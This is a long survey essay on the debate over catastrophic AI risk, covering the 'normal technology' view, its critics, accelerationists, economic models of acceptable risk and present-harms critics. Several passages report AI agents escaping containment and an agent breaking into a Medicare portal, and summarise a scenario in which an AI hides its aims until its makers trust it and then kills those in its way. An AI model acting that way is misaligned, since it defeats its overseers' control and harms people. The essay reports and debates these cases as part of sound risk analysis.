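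Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence meant being able to get what one wants in many areas of life, Stalin would count as the most intelligent person in history. But Stalin's power came from a party, a police force and an army that did what he told them. An AI system could be brilliant and still have no power if people gave it none.

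People have become more powerful mostly through tools rather than changes in the brain, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than the two together. They accept that machines can far outdo people at some tasks, such as chess, but think few real-world tasks are like chess. Much of the error in election forecasts, for example, comes from chance, and more thinking can't remove it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

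The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It cites a spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine could be larger than a human being, because size could mean height, weight or volume. This ambiguity matters only in borderline cases, such as a long thin snake, since a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure. The group also argues that nobody has found a natural ceiling on forecasting ability. In 1980 the best forecasters might have seemed to be professional pundits, but researchers later identified "superforecasters" who beat them, and then learned to combine many people's forecasts into better ones.

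Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these improvements support their argument, because human ability grows through better tools and training. This is a fair reply about forecasting, but it makes their general claim very hard to refute. A person who passes on a machine's advice without understanding it would still count as a human using AI. Whether that person could recognize bad advice matters a good deal to anyone worried about control.

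### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor see the problem as adapting institutions and keeping people in control during a change that takes decades. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work, and they think people can do it in many ways. Requiring a person to approve every action would lose most of the benefit of automation, and the person would end up approving actions without really checking them. Auditors can instead test a system before release and at intervals afterwards, while monitoring alerts people when the system behaves unexpectedly.

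Accidents are the most familiar of the risks Narayanan and Kapoor consider. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in the American stock market, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading. They expect similar learning from accidents with AI. They accept that companies may compete in an arms race to deploy unsafe products, but think each industry needs its own rules. They compare AI with nuclear power, which had no arms race like the one over nuclear weapons, partly because people living near the plants felt the effects of accidents and turned against the technology. They explicitly exclude military AI from the essay, which the AI Futures Project calls a serious gap, because armed forces buy their AI from the same companies as everyone else, and governments may hesitate to restrain companies they need for defence.

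Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse is hard to prevent inside the model because the model often cannot know what its user intends. The same polite email could come from a marketing department or a fraudster. Training models to refuse suspicious requests has proved brittle, and they doubt that anyone can fully fix it. The better defences against phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords, are email filters, safer browsers and trained staff, which work no matter who or what wrote the message.

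"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It argues that before anyone lets an AI system make important decisions, the system will have to perform well on less important ones, and that one that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail on those. The AI Futures Project's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Its developers told it to avoid political correctness, apparently without checking how it would interpret this, and it called itself "MechaHitler" in front of millions of people. The episode was far from a catastrophe, but it is decent evidence that developers don't always test first.

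Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when its true level may be zero and research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements would show whether it was on course to hit. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is similar, whereas the risk of nuclear war depends on events that nobody can yet observe. The AI Futures Project doubts that the line is so clear. Nuclear forecasters also disagree widely, and in the first days of March 2020 people still called a Covid pandemic too speculative to prepare for. The asteroid example supports both sides, since it shows why measurement is worthwhile, but astronomers didn't treat the risk as zero while they were measuring.

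### Resilience and nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit who may build or hold powerful AI. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, which limits the damage from attacks and accidents that nobody can fully foresee or prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience for nearly every danger they discuss. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sorts their proposals into four kinds: protecting democratic institutions, building the skills and powers that defenders need, taking steps that would help however AI turns out, and taking steps that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

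They defended this choice again in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their economic argument but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government powers. In reply, they concede that slow diffusion protects workers from sudden change but does not protect anyone from an attacker, who doesn't need to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what defenders do about it.

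Narayanan and Kapoor model their defenses on computer security. Early computer worms did billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down leading websites. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs, and bounties for people who reported flaws. Fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks, have been "superhuman" at finding some flaws for years, and anyone can use them for free. They have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. To guard against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs materials as well as instructions.

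Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and that it worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and adversaries can match the leading models within months. To keep powerful models out of everyone's hands, governments would have to license releases, restrict models that anyone can download, and perhaps control the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls ineffective, leaving a society that had relied on them with few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that nonproliferation would concentrate power in the few companies that held licences.

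Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience is politically difficult because it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies all to act. The US government is bad at organising that, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They therefore want government to get better at ordinary policymaking. That may be right, but relying on it is risky if the danger arrives before government improves.

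The AI Futures Project agrees with "AI as Normal Technology" about many specific measures, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, and members of both camps later wrote a joint essay. The Project's main objection to resilience is that it assumes defenders can trust their own AI. If the systems on both sides are misaligned, a better balance between attack and defence doesn't help the people who own them.

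### The case that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project says Narayanan and Kapoor judge the speed of AI diffusion by the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine it. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. The two surveys evidently measured different things.

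Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who expects faster change, found a more useful way to describe the disagreement in a 2025 debate with Narayanan, printed as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan asks how long it will be until AI has changed every occupation. She asks when the first explosive consequence could occur. Let Tᵢ be the date on which organisation i starts to rely on AI for decisions that matter. Then

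AI has changed the whole economy at max(T₁, …, Tₙ)

the first disaster becomes possible at min(T₁, …, Tₙ)

Caution in hospitals and courts pushes the date by which every organisation has adopted AI far into the future, but it doesn't delay the first adopters. The AI Futures Project worries about governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies, which are lightly regulated and know how to use their own products. The evidence on slow diffusion is therefore a much better response to fears about the economy than to fears about an AI laboratory.

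The group's deeper objection is recursive self-improvement, which it expects to begin within two to ten years and to make any list of AI's limits out of date. It also doubts that learning has to be as slow as it was for self-driving cars, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Teenagers have already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, however, which somewhat weakens the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI itself, such as the time it takes to run a drug trial. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

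By July 2026 Narayanan was leading with that condition. He told the ICML audience that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, makes future effects very different from past ones. He takes the possibility seriously but said he isn't very worried about it, because no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, and advised his listeners to build skills that complement AI rather than rush to get rich before their skills become worthless. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list two further defences from that summer, which argue that AI won't replace software engineers and that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

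Including the condition is more honest, but it also narrows the view. People who fear superintelligence mostly agree that a technology that doesn't improve itself will spread at something like the usual pace. They fear AI that does improve itself, and Narayanan's framework might not apply to it.

Some readers accept the theory but object to the name. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an exchange from Narayanan's debate with Cotra. Cotra described a world where human chief executives keep their titles but must let AI make the decisions, because every competitor does. Narayanan replied that "we're definitely headed for that world", gradually and over decades, and compared it to running a company with the internet. The post says this sounds like science fiction. It argues that the industrial revolution is a poor guide to machines that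 replace brains, because it replaced muscles and left people to work with their brains. One commenter suggested that the executives might be deferring to many narrow tools rather than to one humanlike machine, which would be less strange.

*Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk in a series of critical perspectives on AI in education, rejects the label from the opposite side. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer both objections by repeating that normal doesn't mean mundane. But a better title would not solve the problem of the executives. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says people should stay in control, and an executive who would go bankrupt by overruling the machine has little control left. Narayanan wasn't sure that this is a safety risk. It seems to depend on whether the executives as a group could still change course if the advice turned out to be bad for everyone.

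A last objection concerns how far ahead to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people in the 1760s could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers, and that we are equally unable to foresee AI beyond the next few decades. A reviewer for the legal scholarship site Jotwell concludes from their essay that laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature and would aim at the wrong targets. The AI Futures Project replies that people today wish earlier generations had acted sooner on climate change and used antibiotics more sparingly. Those generations had some idea of these problems, though, so the strength of the comparison depends on how much anyone now knows about superintelligence.

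### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. When Cotra pressed him, Narayanan said that if training on games and simulations carried over well to messy, open-ended tasks, that would be "very much a point against" the claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. He would also be convinced by an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

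On safety, he would look for signs that attackers were gaining on defenders as AI became more capable. He saw none in 2025, but complained that hardly anyone was measuring this. He knew of no big public contest between automated attackers and defenders since one that ended in 2016. He told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and should build defences that still work when it does. The break-outs of summer 2026 are evidence against his and Kapoor's claim that control isn't particularly hard, because the companies that failed to contain their agents know more about containment than almost anyone. They are weaker evidence against the claim that control is possible, because the companies could still stop the tests.

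Cotra also asked what he would think if AI companies began to defer to their own AI systems in all areas, letting them lead teams, make purchases and move large sums of money. He called that "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views, and he supported rules that would let outsiders see if it was happening.

Earlier in the debate she had proposed an experiment in which AI talks randomly chosen high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that regular testing would give warning long before an experiment like that succeeded, and said he would rather secure the supply of materials than stop AI development. He could see some version of a pause being warranted if the evidence was strong enough and stopping would really keep the ability from attackers.

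## Powerful AI as controllable and worth hastening

Narayanan and Kapoor are calm about AI because they expect its effects to come slowly, but others are calm even though they expect a great deal from it soon. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. But he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he puts extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow.

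People who think powerful AI will mostly do good make two claims. One is that keeping it under control is an engineering job, like making aircraft safe, and that engineers will manage it. The other is that delay does harm, because people will die of diseases that AI could have cured and will stay poorer than they need to be. Someone can hold either claim without the other. Steven Pinker, the psychologist who doubted that language models would keep improving, accepts something like the engineering claim but wants strict oversight and isn't urging anyone to hurry. A person who thought AI quite dangerous might still want it soon if they valued the cures enough.

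### Control as engineering

Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the engineering claim. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually rather than on a particular day. He thinks engineers will first build systems about as clever as a rat or a cat, fix what goes wrong with them and go on to something cleverer. In 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one.

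LeCun also doubts that anyone can make today's chatbots reliably safe, because they produce answers one fragment of a word at a time. He would replace this method with what he calls objective-driven AI, which would predict the results of its possible actions and choose whichever best met the objectives its engineers had written in. Some of these objectives would be guardrails, such as not injuring people, and the system could not carry out a plan that violated one. His confidence in safe human-level AI therefore rests largely on a kind of machine that nobody has finished building. He is relaxed about today's language models because he considers them a dead end.

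LeCun thinks people who fear an AI takeover are attributing a human desire for power to machines. Humans compete for rank because they evolved in hierarchical groups. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they mostly live alone and show little interest in dominating others. He thinks an AI would want to dominate only if someone built it that way, and that other people would then have their own AI systems to stop it, much as the police stop criminals.

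*AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), a Korea Times editorial, argues that follow-up analyses traced the break-ins of summer 2026 mainly to poor engineering and oversight, which companies can correct with familiar measures such as better-sealed test environments and continuous monitoring. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) blames the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" for making a mundane security problem worse. His example is an OpenAI agent that broke into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme.

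If they are right, people already knew how to prevent such incidents, and some of the best-funded companies in the world didn't do it. Pinker concedes part of this. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. That recklessness also makes the comparison with aircraft less comforting. Flying became safe partly because governments certify aircraft, investigators publish the causes of crashes and courts make airlines pay damages. Even if engineers can make AI safe, whether companies do so depends on institutions like these.

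### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence and motive

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI risk. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he considered such debates a spectator sport, and repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paper clip factory. Alexander soon replied with the open letter about Pinker's past predictions. Pinker (2026) gave a much longer answer in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

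Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Pinker rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. In his view, people who fear superintelligence instead imagine a single power that increases from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally omniscience.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument needs nothing deeper. He adds some evidence that intelligence behaves like a single quantity. Researchers have found that rats that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and have found similar patterns in primates and birds. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering.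 Knowing a model's general ability therefore allows a decent guess at its score on a test it has not taken.

Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, summarises Pinker's November answer as the claim that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir. The piece is a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, who awards points to both men. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a December essay, also criticises the elixir view. It objects to Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast, which compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, because grade levels measure intelligence only if children develop along a single line.

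The 80% figure may have a simple explanation. Newer models are built with more data, computing power and money, so they tend to be better at everything, just as newer cars tend to be faster, safer and quieter than old ones without any single property making them so. Alexander's argument doesn't need models to have such a property, but it does need them to keep improving even at the things they do worst, until they pass people at those as well.

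Improvement alone doesn't guarantee that. If people score 100 at some skill and successive models score 90, 95, 97.5 and so on, every model beats the one before and none ever reaches 100. Alexander's earlier point, that nobody knows where the ceiling is, applies here, but it is separate from the argument about a general factor. Pinker's point also has a gap, because a machine with very uneven abilities could still be dangerous if it were strong in the few that matter, such as breaking into computers.

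Pinker also argues that knowledge comes from observation and experiment, so a machine can't get it just by thinking harder. Alexander treats this as part of the same argument and gives the same answer, that each generation of models has beaten the last. This doesn't really answer Pinker, because a better model still can't deduce the side effects of a new drug. A better reply is that an AI needn't know everything to be dangerous, only more than the people trying to stop it. It can also read what people have observed, and run its own experiments where they are easy to run. The need for experiment slows AI a lot in biology but very little in software. Pinker himself counts cyberattacks, bioterrorism and unconstrained AI agents among the risks he takes seriously.

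The disagreement about motives goes back to Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, humans happen to have both intelligence and a taste for domination because evolution gave them both. He also finds the paper clip story absurd, because it requires a machine brilliant enough to take over the Earth but too stupid to see that its makers didn't want that.

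People who fear superintelligence mostly agree with Pinker that intelligence doesn't come with any particular goal, and they conclude that it doesn't come with kindness either. In Robbins's summary, Alexander holds that a machine can develop goals its designers never intended. Developers train a language model by rewarding results, and it may learn something that merely happened to earn the reward. Many who worry about this add that a machine could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power helps with almost any goal. If so, showing that AI lacks a primate's ambitions would not show that it is safe.

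In November Pinker added that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, which he considers insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to give up that control themselves. In one ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, the AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It then gives people cures and prosperity while it covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills people only when they get in its way. The dependence Pinker describes would offer no protection by that stage, but it offers some earlier on. How long that protection lasts depends on how quickly people let AI run mines, power stations and chip plants without them. According to the normal-technology view, that would take decades.

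Alexander and Pinker also disagree about whether to put a number on the risk. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". In a message published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that the people who worry about it build long chains of abstract reasoning from one dubious assumption after another.

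Pinker's complaint is a good one, since an argument with several steps is less likely to be right than any one of them. But if an argument has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%, which is close to Alexander's own figure. To show that the risk is negligible, Pinker would have to show that at least one step is very unlikely, rather than just "dubious".

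### What delay costs

The best-known statement of the second claim is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed down, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was "a form of murder". He listed the precautionary principle (the idea that a new technology should be held back until it is shown to be safe) and the idea of existential risk among the manifesto's enemies. The manifesto gave a wealthy sponsor to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose name mocks effective altruism, the charitable movement that many people worried about AI belong to.

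Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, but that doesn't make him wrong that slowing AI would lead to deaths. But if slowing AI is murder whenever AI would have saved someone, so is hastening it whenever AI kills someone. The accusation therefore doesn't help anyone find out whether AI is more likely to save people or kill them.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which opposes a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, gives a calmer version of this view. It suggests that the usual warnings become much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". An AI that could design a deadly virus could also develop the vaccine, perhaps even a universal one, and might help people deflect an asteroid or prevent a collapse of the food supply. This is a strong objection to stopping all AI research, but a weaker one to banning only superintelligence,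 because a less powerful system might be able to design the vaccine.

Slow AI progress may not be what delays new treatments, either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drug trials are the bottleneck. Where that is true, faster trials might save more patients than faster AI would, with no risk of extinction.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Andreessen didn't say how large a risk the benefits would justify. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, takes up this question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year people run it. He says he made up the risk figures. He asks how long people should run the AI if they want the best outcome on average.

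The answer depends on how much good extra consumption does, which Jones describes with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person, roughly what people can afford to use, and u(c) is the value to a person of a year of life at that level. Death counts as zero, and the constant ū sets how much better life is than death. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, one more dollar does half as much good as before if γ = 1, and a quarter as much if γ = 2.

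The value of γ determines whether the benefit of more wealth has a limit. If γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of good however rich people already are, but if γ = 2, there is an upper limit. Jones sets today's American consumption at 1 and, from what Americans pay to avoid risks to their lives, values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. With γ = 2, the function is then u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so life today scores 6 and infinite wealth would score 7.

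As people get richer, they have more to lose from extinction and less to gain from growth. Jones shows that they should stop when the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 here. With γ = 1 this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With γ = 2 it takes four and a half years, by which time consumption is up 57% and the total risk is about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start with either value of γ.

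Jones notes that poorer people would accept bigger risks, because an extra dollar benefits them more. With γ = 2, his formula implies that someone who consumes half the American average would accept an annual risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the average American. Most of the people deciding how fast to build AI are much richer than the average American.

His second model treats adopting AI as a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or life improves for good. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

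| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies very little risk, but longer lives justify a lot, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. In Jones's baseline, people discount future years at a combined rate of 2%, half for the chance of dying and half for caring less about the future. A steady stream of good years is then worth 1/0.02, or 50, good years. If the death rate halves, the combined rate falls to 1.5% and the stream is worth about 67. Someone offered that increase should accept up to a 25% chance of getting nothing, even if they become no richer.

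Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less, because extinction would be a greater loss. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises as people discount the future less, and in one of Jones's examples it passes 90%. It would be rash to rely on that result, because it comes from a discount rate so close to zero that the longer-lived future becomes almost infinitely valuable. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse than that, and on their view all these figures should be lower.

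The model also assumes that AI will halve the death rate, but it does show which disagreements matter. For LeCun, who puts the risk near zero, AI is worth having at every setting, so the value of γ doesn't matter. At a risk of 20%, the low end of Alexander's range, the gamble is bad with γ at 2 or 3 unless AI greatly lengthens lives, which would make it a good one. Jones suspects that the kind of AI that would enrich people most is also the kind most likely to kill them. The engineering claim in effect denies this, so much of the case for haste depends on that claim.

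Even someone willing to take the gamble could wait. Jones compares using AI with never using it, but he notes that waiting may be best while people find ways to lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to his model. After an error in the extension's code was corrected in August 2025, a pause turned out to be worthwhile at some settings.

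A rough calculation gives an idea of the stakes. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number from the day it arrived, a year's delay would cost about 30 million lives. The world has about 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives as it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by

30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

This counts only people alive today and treats a postponed death as a prevented one. A year's delay could not be worth it to anyone who puts the whole risk below 0.4%. Someone like Hubinger, who puts it above 10%, would need the delay to remove only about a twenty-seventh of the risk. By LeCun's turbojet argument, it might not remove even that much, because engineers learn to make machines safe by building them and may learn very little in a year when nobody builds anything.

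### Regulation and control by a few

People who want to hasten AI see the main problem as delay and the rules that cause it. Many also fear that the same rules would leave AI in the hands of a few. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists wanted alcohol banned and bootleggers stood to profit from the ban. He cast the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers, because costly rules would protect them from smaller rivals. That October, LeCun accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to get such rules. His remedy is open models, which anyone can download, study and change.

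Accelerationists have also organised politically. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Some of this support weakened after the alarm of September 2026. Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million, according to a New York Times report that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Leading AI executives also met at the White House and agreed to outside audits and more oversight by their boards. These promises were voluntary, so an accelerationist could still prefer them to a law.

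Open models would do a lot to keep a few companies from controlling AI, but nobody, including governments, can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. How much this matters depends on whether LeCun is right that other people's AI systems can deal with a malicious one.

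## Present harms and corporate power as the real problem

Accelerationists fear that regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna think that a few companies already control it and are harming people with it. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which calls AI's boosters and its doomers two sides of the same coin. Bender and Hanna say both groups believe that AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will turn out well if people handle it well. They think these shared beliefs help the companies.

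The computer scientist Timnit Gebru came to a similar view through research on bias. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face-analysis programs misidentified the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. She later co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models and refused Google's demand to take her name off it. She lost her job there in 2020; according to Time, Gebru says Google fired her and Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In 2026 she won the Right Livelihood Award for criticising the concentration of power in the AI industry, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*.

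These critics worry about harms such as discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and exploited labour. In Kenya, for example, workers for an OpenAI contractor earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and abuse to help train ChatGPT to avoid such content. The science writer Philip Ball adds fraud, sexual images of children and breaches of copyright. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) adds data centres and the use of AI in war. The critics blame all these harms on companies that choose what to build and rarely have to answer for the results.

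People who hold this view are worried about AI, but their worry doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence. A face-recognition program can send the police to the wrong house whether or not anyone ever builds a machine smarter than people. Most of them also think the extinction scenarios are baseless, but Gary Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus warned in October 2026 that AI would cost lives and said that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks would be enough.

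Critics often make three claims without distinguishing them: that present harms are certain and so should come first, that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from those harms, and that such talk advertises AI companies' power.

### Whether certain harms should come first

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, is named for the opposite rule, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

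A simple case shows why certainty alone doesn't settle the order. Suppose one project would certainly save 1,000 lives, and another would lower the chance that all 8 billion people die by one in a million. On average the second project saves

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

and so does more good. But nobody could check the "one in a million". If the true figure were one in a hundred million, the project would save only 80 lives on average, and its organisers might never find out. Someone who repairs a biased hiring program can test it again the next day. Knowing that a harm exists is useful mainly because people can then see whether their remedy works.

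The arithmetic also leaves out an argument from justice. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, observe that people who work on extinction mostly want to protect the greatest number, including future generations. People who work on present harms tend to give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. For them, a bank whose software wrongly refuses loans should stop doing so now, whatever may happen later. That is a good reason not to neglect present harms, but it doesn't show that work on extinction should wait, because extinction would kill the worst-off too.

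The harms on the critics' lists also vary in certainty. Fraudsters plainly use AI, but Ball's fear that deepfakes will subvert democracy is partly a forecast. In an essay for Prospect, he also worries that AI could help people develop bioweapons, though he admits this might be hard in practice.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says claims about extinction may conveniently obscure the real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball (2026) agrees in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

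Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individual readers from those harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across topics. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

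The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June change could easily be chance.

The result closest to a distraction effect came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent findings by luck even if none of the hypotheses were true. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed the usual threshold. It did not recur in the larger June study, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11. The June participants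 thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

A few stories about extinction don't seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the result and argues that concerns about AI usually support each other.

The experiments can't show the effects on funding or legislation. A participant can rate two dangers as serious, but a foundation can't spend the same $10 million on both, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. The experiments also can't show how years of such stories affect what editors choose to print, because participants read only five headlines, once.

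There is little evidence on whether concern about extinction draws funding away from work on present harms. Gebru told The Markup that researchers who uncover harms are "extremely under-resourced". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, guesses that people worried about extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, if not more. Both could be right even if no money was diverted, since the donors might never have paid for research on bias. Finding out would require tracking particular funders to see whether their grants for work on present harms shrank as their grants for work on extinction grew.

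*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the claim that concern about existential risk distracts lawmakers from AI's present harms, and finds the claim largely unsupported. One of its examples is California governor Gavin Newsom, who in September 2024 vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks and signed others on deepfakes. The paper accepts that some distraction could still occur, and one governor's decisions can't rule that out.

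The alarm of September 2026 may even have helped. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* is scathing about the alarm but calls it good news that more lawmakers are talking seriously about regulation, and mentions new action by states and cities. How much this helps people whom AI is harming now will depend on what the laws cover, since a rule about superintelligence would not help someone whom a program has wrongly refused a loan.

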